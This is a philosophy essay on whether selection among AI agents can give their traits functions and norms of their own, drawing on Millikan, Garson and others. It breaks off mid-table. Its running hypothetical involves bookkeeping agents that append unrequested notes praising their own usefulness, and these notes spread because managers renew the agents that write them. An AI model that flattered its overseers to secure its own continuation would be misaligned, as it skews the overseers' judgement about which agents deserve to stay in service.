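# Selected-effects functions in evolving populations of AI agents

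## Functions, AI agents and the question of whose norms they are

The selected-effects account, a theory in the philosophy of biology, holds that a trait's function is the past effect for which selection favoured traits of its kind. On this account, hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts survive and breed. Philosophers developed the theory for organs and animal behaviour, but its central idea is selection within a population, which does not require living tissue. Companies now run large numbers of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, and they copy some, alter others and shut others down. If a trait spreads among these agents because of its effects, without anyone planning it, the account seems to give the trait a function that no designer gave it. This matters beyond biology because some philosophers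 hold that a system is an agent in the full sense only if it acts by norms of its own.

Suppose a company rents out several hundred AI agents that do bookkeeping for small firms. After a chance change in the text it keeps as memory, one agent begins to end each job with a short, unrequested note praising its own usefulness. The managers who decide each month which agents to renew read the note, and they renew that agent somewhat more often than its rivals. When a manager needs another agent, she copies one she already has, including its memory, so any habit of writing the note is copied too. After a year, most of the agents write such a note. Is winning renewals the note's function, or only one of its effects?

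### Function, accident and malfunction

Traits do many things that are not their functions. The heart pumps blood and makes a beating sound, but only pumping is its function. Noses help us breathe and also hold up glasses. Zebra stripes probably deter biting flies, and they also entertain safari guests. Philosophers call the extra effects accidents, even when they are useful. A trait's function therefore can't be just what the trait does, which is the answer biologists often gave when the philosopher Justin Garson asked them, as he reports in *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* (2019).

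The simple answer also doesn't allow for failure. A stomach that a drug overdose has shut down cannot digest food, yet digesting food is still its function, which is why we say that something is wrong with it. A function is therefore what a trait is supposed to do, even if a particular heart or stomach can't do it. Many philosophers of biology mean no more than this when they call functions "normative". In a later article, Garson describes his own use of the word as deflationary, meaning only that a trait with a function can fail to perform it. Rocks have no functions by that test, because nothing has gone wrong with a rock that lacks the minerals a prospector hoped to find.

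The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), in its 2026 revision, lists three things that philosophers usually want from a theory of function. It should help to explain why the trait is there, it should separate functions from accidents, and it should make sense of malfunction. Three families of theory compete:

- Selected-effects theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander among others developed, find a trait's function in the history of selection that explains its presence.
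- Causal-role theories, which philosophers associate above all with Robert Cummins, equate a part's function with what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system.
- Organizational theories equate a part's function with its contribution to a self-maintaining system that in turn maintains the part, as the heart circulates the oxygen that heart muscle itself needs.

The choice of theory affects whether something counts as malfunctioning. Cummins accepts that his causal-role theory does not allow for malfunction. On his view, a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because of a hole in its wall lacks the function of doing so. Suppose one of the bookkeeping agents writes its renewal note to a log file that nobody opens. On a causal-role theory, the note does not have the function of winning renewals, because it contributes nothing to them. On the selected-effects account, it has that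 function, because notes of its kind spread by winning renewals, but it fails to perform it. An organizational theorist would first ask whether the agent is a self-maintaining system.

### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes what text should come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) stress in *Transforming Agency* that such a model amounts to little on its own. While running, it retains no trace of what it processes except its own output, which is fed back in as input. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions to himself. Engineers turn the model into an agent by adding memory stores, routines for planning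 and for checking its own work, tools such as search engines and programming consoles, and exchanges with other agents.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "agent" only for the wrapper that coordinates all this. The wrapper sends an outside model provider a plain-language statement of its intended function, gets back text and instructions for tools, and accepts or rejects what the tools return. "Function" here has its engineering sense of a purpose that someone has written down. The renewal note does not appear in any such statement, so any function it has must come from elsewhere.

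The parts of an agent that matter for selection are its weights, instructions, tools and memory. Two agents can run on identical weights and differ only in their instructions and memory. Instructions and memory are usually text, so copying an agent may only require copying some files. Variation arises when someone edits the instructions, when a provider changes the model, or when an agent adds a line to its memory.

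Several parties can affect whether an agent lasts. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) distinguishes the user, who relies on the agent to get tasks done, from the operator, who is concerned with security, monitoring, cost and compliance. It also includes the providers of the model and the tools. An operator can retire a single agent, while a model provider can retire the model that thousands of agents run on.

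Selection requires a population, and a large number of agents does not necessarily form one. According to Garson, the members must at least affect one another's chances of surviving, reproducing or persisting. Pebbles scattered on a beach do not meet this condition, because the rate at which one wears away does not affect the others. The bookkeeping agents meet it if the managers have a limited budget, because each renewal then takes a place that another agent might have had.

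### Why norms matter to agency

A norm here is a standard of success, by which a system's activity can go right or wrong. In much research on AI, a norm is instead a social rule. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, look for norms in groups of AI systems. They count a regularity as a norm only if members of the group maintain it by rewarding or punishing one another and similar groups could have settled on a different one. The standard example is the side of the road on which people drive. Renewal notes could spread through the bookkeeping agents without any agent rewarding or punishing another for writing them, so they need not be a norm in this social sense.

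Standards of that sort are part of an influential definition of agency. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complained that cognitive science and robotics used the word "agent" without defining it, and they proposed three conditions. An agent must be an individual, meaning that it distinguishes itself from its surroundings without needing an observer to draw the boundary. It must be a source of its own activity, able to change how it interacts with its environment. And it must regulate that activity by norms that it generates itself. They consider each condition necessary and the three together sufficient. Their test cases show how a system can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others.

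| Case | An individual? | Source of the activity? | Meets a norm of its own? | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

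The verdicts concern only the activity, so a person with a tremor is an agent in other respects, but the tremor is not an action because there is no standard it could meet or miss. The bacterium has such a standard because it is precarious, meaning that its metabolism has to keep running or the cell falls apart. This makes sugar good for it and poison bad for it, whether or not anybody is watching.

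A norm that a designer imposes does not seem to count as the agent's own. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only satisfies external constraints, for instance by optimizing a function someone else has fixed, should not serve as a model of agency. They do not require an agent to be alive, and they allow its self-maintaining processes to be habits or patterns of neural activity. They also allow norms to originate outside the individual. A person can internalize social norms, act by them, and be better or worse off depending on whether they succeed.

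Barandiaran and Almendros find that a system like ChatGPT does not meet this definition, because it sets no goals for itself, runs no risk of falling apart if it does badly, and was shaped in training by a measure of error that lies wholly outside its own operation. They grant that the additions that turn a model into an agent bring it closer to being a source of its activity, but they do not think these additions give it norms. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, would drop the term "AI agent" altogether, because an algorithm's goals always ultimately come from a programmer or some other living agent. This argument does not depend on Jaeger's forecast that current methods are extremely unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that norms govern from systems that people merely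 evaluate against norms, and it places today's optimization-based AI in the second group.

Jaeger's case in particular assumes that somebody set whatever standard an AI system has. This is plausible for the bookkeeping, since the company built the agents to keep accounts and the firms pay for accurate ones. Such a standard is a designer-derived norm, meaning that the system has it only because a maker or user wants something from the system. The assumption is harder to apply to the renewal note, because nobody wanted it.

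### The argument from selection that no one controls

The renewal note suggests a way for AI agents to come by norms that are not on loan from their makers. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. In some populations of AI agents, traits spread or last because of what they do.
2. A history of this kind gives a trait a function.
3. Where no one controls the selection, no designer supplied that function.
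4. A function that no designer supplied is a norm of the agent's own.

Therefore some AI agents have norms of their own.

Step 1 is an empirical claim, and it holds only if the flattering notes are common because they win renewals. Showing that they are common is not enough. If a new version of the underlying model had a tendency toward sales talk from its training text, every agent might start writing flattering notes at once, for reasons unrelated to renewals.

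Step 2 applies the selected-effects account, so anyone who thinks that functions are only present causal roles will reject that step. People who accept the account may still disagree about the step, because the traditional version requires copying. If the managers never copied an agent and only kept the ones with notes for longer, the notes would get a function only on a broader version such as Garson's, which counts being retained longer than rivals as well as being reproduced.

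People make every decision in the example, but this need not rule out step 3, because the managers choose agents rather than notes and might not approve of what swayed them if they knew. If the rental company had tested fifty notes and installed the most effective one, someone would have been in charge of the selection. Garson points out that minds can take part in a selection process, as they do in sexual selection, without the resulting function depending on anyone's present aims or values. Step 3 is also conditional, so the conclusion requires at least one real population in which traits spread through their effects and no one is in control.

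Most of the difficulty lies in step 4. A function does not necessarily belong to the agent just because no designer supplied it. It might belong to the note, or to the part of the memory text that produces the note, just as pumping is a function of the heart even though the animal dies when the pumping stops. The argument may also use "norm" in two senses. The history in step 2 establishes a norm in Garson's thin sense, a standard that a trait can fail to meet. Barandiaran and colleagues want a standard whose violation is a failure for the system itself, and defenders of the organizational account deny that past selection alone can supply one. The renewal note could still meet their standard, because an agent whose notes stop working is more likely to be shut down, so the failure affects whether that agent continues.

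The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a different reason for doubting step 4, drawn from the debate about intentionality, the "aboutness" of thoughts and words. A familiar objection to thinking machines is that human thoughts are about things in their own right, while a computer's states are about things only because a programmer made them so. Most defenders of machine thought reply that computers can have this original intentionality too. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) reports that Dennett instead replied that humans do not have it either, because natural selection designed us and our intentionality is derived from that process just as a robot's is derived from its makers. Nanay rejects this reasoning on biological grounds. Step 4 relies on a contrast between norms that are a system's own and norms it gets from something else, and if Dennett is right,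 that contrast does not separate humans from machines.

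## The selected-effects account of function

### From Wright's formula to Millikan's definition

Modern versions of the account go back to a formula that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973. For Wright, to say that the function of X is Z is to say two things:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Chlorophyll satisfies both clauses of Wright's formula for function, since plants have chlorophyll because it enables photosynthesis, and photosynthesis happens because plants have chlorophyll. Wright wanted a single formula for organs and tools, so he mentioned neither natural selection nor conscious design, either of which can make the first clause true. For example, an engineer puts an adjusting screw in an engine because it will let mechanics set the valves, and mechanics can set the valves because the screw is there. Wright also held that a windshield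 washer switch that is already defective when the car leaves the factory still has the function of working the washers, although the switch does not satisfy the second clause, read strictly.

The word "because" in Wright's first clause poses a larger difficulty. The clause is in the present tense, and what a thing does now can't have caused it to be here. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, complains that Wright refuses to read the clause as "because things like X did Z in the past" and never explains what else it could mean. She denies that her analysis and Wright's overlap at all, though philosophers commonly group them together.

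Her own definition, which she first gave in a 1984 book, puts the causes in the past. Roughly, an item has F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

- **Direct proper function:** The item is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that performed F partly because of the properties that were copied, and it exists because they performed F.
- **Derived proper function:** The item is the product of some device that has F as a proper function and that normally performs F by producing an item like this one.

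Copying here covers more than biological reproduction. *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a lecture handout on Millikan's book, gives three conditions: the copy shares properties with the original, a law explains why it shares them, and the dependence is causal. Mass-produced goods are therefore copies of a prototype and not of one another. An AI agent's memory file also meets these conditions. When a manager copies an agent, the new file contains the line about closing notes because the old file did, and if the old line had been different, the new one would have been too.

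Items connected in this way form what Millikan calls a reproductively established family. Genes form a first-order family because each gene is a copy of an earlier gene. Hearts form a higher-order family, whose members come from something that has the function of producing them. Each heart grows under the direction of copied genes and is not itself a copy of another heart. The bookkeeping agents have the same two levels. The line in memory is copied directly, while the language model writes a new note at the end of each job, and the wording can vary. The notes still belong to one family because copies of the same line produce them.

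The 1984 book adds a comparison to the condition for direct functions. Some ancestors of the item must have performed F. Having the relevant character must also have correlated with F, across a set of cases that includes things without that character, because the character helped to cause F. This correlation must help explain why the item exists. For the renewal note, this means that earlier notes won renewals, that agents with notes won more renewals than agents without them because of the notes, and that today's note exists partly for that reason.

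The comparison with rivals excludes cases that an appeal to past effects alone would include. Clouds produce rain, which fills lakes, and water evaporating from the lakes forms new clouds. Clouds exist today partly because earlier clouds produced rain, yet producing rain is not a cloud's purpose. As Millikan (2021) points out in *Biofunctions*, a description that mentions only the useful effects of ancestors fits every stage of any cycle. Clouds have no proper function because no rival clouds were displaced for failing to produce rain.

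Millikan's definition of function is theoretical, like the statement that water is H₂O. People who had never heard of hydrogen could recognize water but could not have given that definition. A standard objection to the selected-effects account is that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart more than two centuries before Darwin, so the meaning of "function" cannot involve natural selection. Millikan accepts that this would be a good objection to an analysis of what people mean by the word, but she is not offering one. Garson defends the account in the same way.

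### Functions that a thing gets from its producer

Something with no ancestors can still have a derived proper function. A chameleon may sit on a leaf with blotches that no chameleon has matched before, and its skin may then take on a new pattern. Kingsbury explains in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* how this pattern can have a function. The mechanism that changes the skin has the function of matching it to whatever the animal sits on, and thereby hiding the animal from predators. The new pattern derives its own function, hiding the animal, from that mechanism.

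Only some of the producer's functions pass to the product. For a function to pass, Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* requires the producer to have the function of making the product and a further function that it performs by making it, and to have made this product in more or less the usual way. For example, a bee that has found nectar performs a dance that shows other bees where to fly. The mechanism behind the dance has the functions of producing a dance that fits the nectar's location, sending bees there and bringing in nectar. A particular dance may then have the derived function of sending bees southeast, even if no earlier dance did.

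Suppose that the line in an agent's memory leads it to praise whatever it did on the job. After working for a bakery, one agent writes that it has saved the owner from paying three flour invoices twice, a sentence no agent has written before. If selection has favoured the habit because it produces praise that suits the job, the new sentence has the derived function of winning this renewal. Millikan thinks that tools get functions from human purposes in a similar way, so the agents' bookkeeping would have a function derived from the company's intentions. This leaves open whether a derived function can be a thing's own.

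Roloff notes that the first occurrence of a trait has no function unless an established mechanism produced it while performing its own function. The first renewal note came from a chance change in memory, so it had no function, however well it worked. If a memory routine whose function was to record what pleases managers had written the line instead, even the first note could have had a derived function.

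### Neander's definition and things without genes

Karen Neander's 1991 definition is closer to biology. As quoted in *Etiological Theories of Function* (Buller, 1998), it defines the function of an organism's trait as whatever traits of that type did that both contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype that the trait expresses. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives.

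Neander and Millikan agree on the function of hearts but differ over what else can have a function. Neander defines function in terms of organisms, genotypes and natural selection. Millikan defines it only in terms of copying and its causes, and she intended her definition from the start to cover words, customs and tools as well as organs. She says she meant "biological" in the title of her 1984 book broadly or metaphorically. Neander also aimed to analyse a concept, while Millikan did not.

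Only Millikan's definition therefore applies to AI agents as it stands. One could extend Neander's by treating the memory text as the genotype and the note as the trait it expresses, but the conclusion would then depend on how good that analogy is. Neander also put the core of her view more simply, saying that a trait's function is the effect for which it was selected. That version does not mention genes and would cover the note.

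Her longer definition does have the advantage of excluding a kind of gene that Peter Godfrey-Smith raised as a problem, because it requires the trait to have helped the organism that carried it. In fruit flies, a gene called segregation distorter disrupts the development of sperm that carry the rival version of the gene. A male with one copy of the distorter passes it on in 95 to 99% of his working sperm, while males with two copies are sterile or die young. This disruption explains why the gene survives, but biologists do not call it the gene's function. To exclude such cases, Godfrey-Smith required a trait to contribute to the larger system that contains it. The renewal note passes this test at the level of the agent, since an agent with a note is more likely to stay in service. A line of text that copied itself into other agents' memories and made them crash would fail the test.

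### The renewal note in figures

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 bookkeeping agents, 200 write the note. Each month the managers renew 90% of the note-writers and 60% of the others, then fill the vacancies by copying the survivors in proportion to their numbers. In the first month they renew 180 note-writers and 480 others, so note-writers make up 27.3% of the 660 survivors. The copying leaves that share unchanged.

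| Round | Note-writers at the start | Note-writers renewed | Others renewed | Note-writers' share after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 180 | 480 | 27.3% |
| 2 | 273 | 245 | 436 | 36.0% |
| 3 | 360 | 324 | 384 | 45.8% |

If p is the note-writers' share before a round, their share afterwards is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.6(1 − p)). The ratio of note-writers to others grows by half each round, because 0.9 is one and a half times 0.6. At that rate, note-writers are in the majority after four rounds and make up 97% of the fleet after twelve. These figures are averages, and chance matters most while a trait is rare. If there is only one note-writer, it has a one in ten chance of disappearing in its first month, and the habit would disappear with it.

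The share of agents with the habit rises because the managers renew those agents at a higher rate than the others. Copying restores the number of agents and, as Millikan's definition requires, passes the habit to new ones.

### Selection of a trait and selection for an effect

The results in the table could have occurred even if the note had done nothing. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait, which means only that things with the trait did better, from selection *for* it, which means that the trait caused them to do better. Buller illustrates the distinction with polar bears, whose warm coats are also heavy. Since the same bears have both properties, warm-coated bears and heavy-coated bears have the same average fitness. But warmth helped the bears survive and weight did not, so there was selection *for* warm coats and only selection *of* heavy ones.

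A second line in memory could correspond to the warm coat. Suppose that the 200 agents that write the note also have an instruction to check every total twice, because managers copied both lines from the same file. These agents make fewer mistakes, so managers renew them more often. The note-writers' share would rise exactly as in the table, but the checking instruction would cause the rise, so winning renewals would not be the note's function.

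Telling the two histories apart requires separating the lines. The company could delete one or both from some agents, let the managers decide on renewals as usual, and compare the rates.

| Lines in memory | Renewed if only the note matters | Renewed if only the checking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Note and checking | 90% | 90% |
| Note only | 90% | 60% |
| Checking only | 60% | 90% |
| Neither | 60% | 60% |

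Rates in between would suggest that both lines contribute. Even a clear result is only indirect evidence, because the experiment measures what the note does now, while its function depends on what notes did while they were spreading. If the managers have changed since then, or now respond less to flattery, the result may be misleading.

Sober's distinction also brings causal roles back into a historical theory, because we can't know what selection favoured a trait for without knowing how the trait contributed to its bearers' success. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, therefore identifies a trait's proper functions with the causal roles that explain the fitness of its ancestors. Buller argues that every version of the account needs an analysis of this kind. For the note, that means finding out how it influenced the managers. They may have believed the praise,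 or the note may only have reminded them that the agent existed, in which case a plain signature might have worked as well.

A causal chain of this sort usually gives a trait several functions. Millikan doubts that any biological trait has just one, because each effect helps to bring about the next. If the managers believed the praise, the note has the functions of getting read, raising their opinion of the agent, winning renewal and getting the agent's memory copied. Making the agent's output longer is not one of its functions, because length did not help.

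### When the note malfunctions

Suppose the note did spread by winning renewals. Even when it is most successful, it changes the outcome for only 30 of every 100 agents that write it. Another 60 would have been renewed anyway, and 10 lose their places despite it. But a proper function does not require a high rate of success. Millikan observes that mating displays are for attracting mates, even though a typical display may well fail to attract one. Past displays only need to have worked often enough to explain why displays exist today.

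Millikan distinguishes failures caused by a defect in the item from those caused by its surroundings. A deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing, and a mispronounced word keeps the function of the word the speaker was copying. A note that breaks off halfway because the agent reached a length limit is defective in the same way. An item without defects can also fail because the conditions that helped its ancestors are missing, as when a note goes to a log file nobody opens.

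Millikan calls the conditions under which ancestors succeeded "Normal", capitalised because they need not be common now. For the note, these conditions include a manager who reads it and is free to act on what she thinks. A trait can also produce the right result in the wrong way. Kingsbury imagines a bright green chameleon on a brown log, so conspicuous that a passer-by moves it to the grass. Its colour has saved it from predators, but not in the way that explains why chameleons change colour. Likewise, a note might win a renewal because a faulty spreadsheet ranks agents by the length of their reports.

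An item can perform its proper function without doing anyone any good. Millikan took "proper" from the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", and she insists that proper functions are normative only in the thin sense, without being evaluative. For example, the bookkeeping firm's clients might be better off if its renewal notes failed to perform their function.

### An agent assembled by chance

Because the account relies on history, it leads to a verdict that many people find hard to accept. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree near him in a swamp. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy articles. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognize Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by the sounds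 he makes. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984.

Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, explains that Davidson was concerned with the years of learning that Swampman, his replica, lacked, while she was concerned with the missing evolutionary history. On her view, without that history Swampman's heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and none of his organs can be defective. She writes that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Theories that base function only on what a thing can do now give Swampman's organs the same functions as Davidson's, which is what most people would say.

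Millikan replies that the double shows only how reliable the outward signs of function are. In the real world, nothing nearly as complex as a human body has come about by accident, so anything with a working heart also has the right history. A double's heart would be like fool's gold, similar enough to the real thing to deceive an expert. She also argues that Swampman does not belong with other people in a kind that science can study. Humans resemble one another because their genes are copied from a common stock and selection removes many of the variations. Swampman resembles Davidson because the two have the same structure, and nothing connects him with humans in general. As Millikan reports it, Neander replies that biologists define species in a way that excludes Swampman, and that philosophers have no business changing the definition. Millikan asks why it matters whether philosophers defer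 to biologists, and thinks anyone in this debate has to show that it is about more than words.

Random faults on a disk could likewise produce an agent identical, bit for bit, to one of the bookkeeping agents in the fleet, with the same weights, instructions and memory. If this new agent did the accounts and signed off with a note, the note would have no function on Millikan's definition, although an identical note from the original agent would have one.

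Identical agents are common, but they normally share a history because somebody copied one from another. A whole agent assembled by chance is as far-fetched as Swampman, but a single line of memory could plausibly arise that way. A fault or an odd choice of words could give one agent the same sentence that selection has spread through the rest of the fleet, and Millikan's point about complexity does not apply to anything so short.

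Her position is still defensible here, because a statement about function is supposed to help explain why something is there. It would be false to say that the sentence that arose by chance is there because earlier sentences led to renewals. But if managers prefer that agent to its rivals because of its note, and then copy it, the sentence in the copies has the usual history. In practice, this means that nobody can establish the function of an agent's trait by examining the agent alone, because they also need records of what was copied from what, and why.

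### When the selecting effect has ceased

A trait may also have the right history but no longer do anything useful. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the example of the human appendix, which evolved as a home for bacteria that break down cellulose. Humans no longer need to digest cellulose. If any past selection is enough to give a trait a function, the appendix still has the function of housing these bacteria, and every human appendix fails to perform it. It seems more natural to say that the appendix has lost that function.

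Godfrey-Smith's 1994 "modern history" version of the account gives this result by counting only recent selection. Garson now includes this restriction in his statement of the traditional theory, on which a function is what a trait was "selected for recently". The modern history version leaves open how recent the selection has to be.

The difference matters for AI agents because the people who run them can suddenly change the basis of selection. Suppose that after the third round the company has a program decide renewals instead of its managers, and the program counts bookkeeping errors and ignores the notes. It renews 75% of both groups, so the note-writers' share stays at 45.8%. If any past selection counts, the notes will have the function of winning renewals for as long as agents keep copying the habit. On the modern-history version, they keep that function for a while and then become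 a relic, like the appendix. It seems sensible to measure this delay in rounds of renewal rather than years, since a fleet renewed monthly goes through twelve rounds in the year that many animals take to breed once.

Counting only recent selection creates its own difficulty. According to Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, many traits with functions may not have been under recent selection for them, either because the trait no longer varies or because selection has maintained it for some other effect. The renewal note would soon be in that position even if the managers stayed in charge. At the original rates, only about one agent in 1,000 would lack the note after twenty rounds. Once every agent had the note, selection could no longer favour agents with it over agents without it. The note would then lose its function, although an agent without it would still do worse if one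 appeared.

Schwartz instead proposes a "Continuing Usefulness" account, which requires lasting usefulness rather than recent competition. Buller goes further with a "weak" version, on which a trait has a function if it can be inherited and contributed to the fitness of its bearers' ancestors, even if no alternative ever existed. Under either account, the note would keep its function in a fleet where every agent writes it, provided it still helps agents stay in service. Under Buller's, the note would also have a function if every agent had written it from the beginning.

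## Which histories count as selection

Every version of the account so far requires a trait to be copied or inherited from earlier instances of itself. But even if the managers only renewed agents and never copied them, the notes' success could still help explain why so many of the remaining agents write notes.

### Lasting longer without being copied

Garson thinks a history of this kind can be enough. On his generalized selected-effects account, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce more or last longer than its rivals in a population. The second option covers things that cannot reproduce. The main example in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) is synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell acts on another.

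When a rat is born, several nerve cells connect to each of its muscle fibres. Two weeks later only one does, because the synapses on a fibre compete for a single place. Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found signs of similar competition in kittens in the 1960s. If a kitten had one eye covered from birth, most cells in its visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, even after the covered eye was opened. The working eye's synapses had apparently displaced the covered eye's. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept cells that responded to both.

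On Garson's view, a synapse that wins such a contest acquires the function of doing whatever made it outlast its rivals, in this case carrying visual information. He treats trial-and-error learning the same way. A baby may discover that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a soft one, and the habit of crying piercingly then replaces the other. Millikan also thinks trial and error creates functions, but she regards each repetition of a behaviour as a copy of an earlier one. Garson finds it more natural to say that one disposition has lasted while others have faded.

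Garson's main argument is that a history of outlasting rivals does the three things that lead philosophers to accept the traditional account: it explains why a trait is there, separates functions from accidents and allows for malfunction. If a neuroscientist asks why a cell in the kitten's cortex connects only with cells serving the uncovered eye, a good answer is that those synapses carry visual information. A synapse can also fail to do its job, as happens in Alzheimer's disease. Garson concludes that it is arbitrary to require copying. His argument addresses only people who already accept the selected-effects account, and it does not depend on how closely the pruning of synapses resembles natural selection.

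Millikan can reach a similar conclusion about the kitten with a different argument. The brain's ability to select synapses evolved because it helped animals adapt to their surroundings, so a synapse the brain retains can derive a function from that ability. Garson accepts derived functions but considers it unnecessary to invoke them here.

### Rocks on a beach and a leaking hose

In 2008, Justine Kingsbury pointed out a problem for any such extension. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach faster than the hard ones, so eventually mostly hard rocks remain. Their hardness explains why they are still there, yet nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting erosion, or that a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned.

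In the 1970s, Christopher Boorse gave another counterexample to Wright's formula. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak is there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there, so the leak satisfies both of Wright's clauses. Selected-effects theorists can reply that there was only one leak, and it did not outlast or outbreed any rival. A fault in an AI agent could persist in the same way, for instance if it garbled the agent's reports and they crashed the program that would have marked the agent for retirement. If there were only one such agent, the fault would persist because of its effects, but not through selection.

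The reply is harder to give if there are many leaks. If a hundred laboratories each had one leaking hose, the scientists would mend the leaks where the gas was weak, and the leaks where it was strong would stay. Strong leaks would then outlast weak ones, as hard rocks outlast soft ones.

Garson answers all these cases by requiring that selection take place in a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Neither the leaks nor the scattered rocks form such a population, so on his view neither strong gas nor hardness has a function.

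Critics then changed the example so that the rocks do interact. Neander suggested a pile in which the waves grind hard rocks against soft ones. Garson replied that each member of a population must affect many of the others, not just its neighbours. In a pyramid of ten rocks, he counted 18 pairs in contact out of a possible 45, which gives a "linkage" of 0.4. The linkage among synapses competing for one muscle fibre is close to 1, because one synapse's success means failure for the rest. But Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, notes that three rocks that all touch one another have a linkage of exactly 1. Brandon Conley imagined a machine that shakes a container of rocks so hard that they constantly collide.

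Peter Schulte suggested that the rocks lack competition. A mouse that beats another to a food pellet benefits itself and harms its rival by the same act, whereas a hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one. Garson adopts this idea in his 2024 revision, with two changes. He thinks Schulte's definition is too broad, because an animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms others in the course of helping itself but isn't competing with them by fouling it. He also wants to include cooperation, as when animals help one another reach the water.

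He therefore redefines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type whose use of common resources affects one another's ability to use them, and so affects one another's prospects. Rocks in a shaking machine don't use any common resource, so they are not a population, however often they collide.

### Objections to the population requirement

Roloff thinks nobody has shown where a population of merely persisting things ends. In one of Garson's examples, an octopus has a nerve cell that responds to crabs and connects to two others, one that causes attack and one that causes retreat. When a crab hurts the octopus, the octopus's brain weakens the connection to the attack cell, and the connection to the retreat cell survives. Garson treats these two connections as the relevant rivals. But nerve cells survive only if their octopus does, so they also compete with the nerve cells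 of every other octopus in the area. If all of those cells belong to the population, comparing the two connections no longer explains much.

Roloff wrote this before Garson's revision, which removes part of the difficulty. The revision excludes predators and their prey, for example, because they are not of the same type. It does not clearly exclude the nerve cells of other octopuses, which are of the same type and live off the same crabs. A similar question arises for the bookkeeping agents, which compete with one another for the managers' budget and with other companies' agents for clients. It seems reasonable to count only the agents among which the managers choose, but that restriction depends on knowing how renewals work and does not follow from the definition.

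Roloff also doubts that lasting explains the same thing as copying. Copying can spread a trait by adding new instances, but without copying a population can only shrink. A thing that lasts also keeps nearly all its properties, so its history explains why it is still here but not why it has one trait rather than another. Roloff concludes that functions acquired by lasting are at best borderline cases, and he prefers Millikan's derived functions as an account of what happens in the brain. Garson has a partial answer. He thinks statements of function explain how common a trait is in a population, and he doubts that even natural selection explains why a particular zebra has stripes.

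Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, objects that Garson's requirement excludes too much. Two plants at the edge of a desert can differ in how well they withstand drought without affecting each other. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they need can divide at different rates, so the faster strain becomes more common. The biologist Richard Lewontin called the second case natural selection, and the simplest mathematical models of selection leave out interaction. Bourrat therefore accepts that a beach rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion.

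He considers this a weak and uninteresting function, because things that only persist can't accumulate improvements. An eye evolves through many rounds in which a useful variant multiplies and some of its descendants vary again. Bourrat suggests measuring how much change selection has produced in each case. Functions would then come in degrees, and a rock's would be far weaker than a heart's.

Garson replies that a theory of function should fit how biologists use the word, and they do not treat rocks as things that can malfunction. He grants that biologists also use "population" for whatever lives in a given area. But under that usage, the investigator decides whether the population is the wolves of northern Idaho or those of all North America, and Garson wants functions to exist independently of anyone's interests.

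This reply gives Garson a reason to choose his definition, but it does not resolve the bacteria case. Suppose one strain divides faster because of an enzyme it inherited. Millikan's definition requires a comparison with things that lack the enzyme, and the slower strain provides one, so the enzyme can have a function. Under Garson's definition, it has no function while food is unlimited. Garson says his account keeps every function the traditional account assigns, but this is true only if traditional theorists also adopt his population requirement, as he thinks they should.

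### Three histories of the renewal note

The disagreement affects what one should say about AI agents, because a habit of writing notes could become common in several ways.

In one fleet of 1,000 agents, the budget lets managers renew exactly 700 in each monthly round. They are one and a half times as likely to renew an agent that writes notes as one that doesn't. They fill the other 300 places with new agents that have blank memories, and one in five of these happens to start writing notes. If p is the note-writers' share before a round, their share afterwards is 1.05p / (1 + 0.5p) + 0.06, where the last term comes from the new agents. A share of 20% rises to 25% after one round and 43% after twelve, then levels off at about 44%, whereas with copying it approached 100%.

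In another case, 1,000 client firms each run one agent on their own machine. Each firm decides whether to keep its agent, and no firm's decision affects another's. As before, agents that write notes stay in service longer, and nobody copies them.

The last case involves a single model and no renewals. A developer trains it by gradient descent on a collection of reports, many of which happen to end in self-praise. The training program measures how badly the model predicts the text, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. After many such steps, the model writes its own notes.

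| History | Millikan | Garson (2024) | Roloff | Bourrat |
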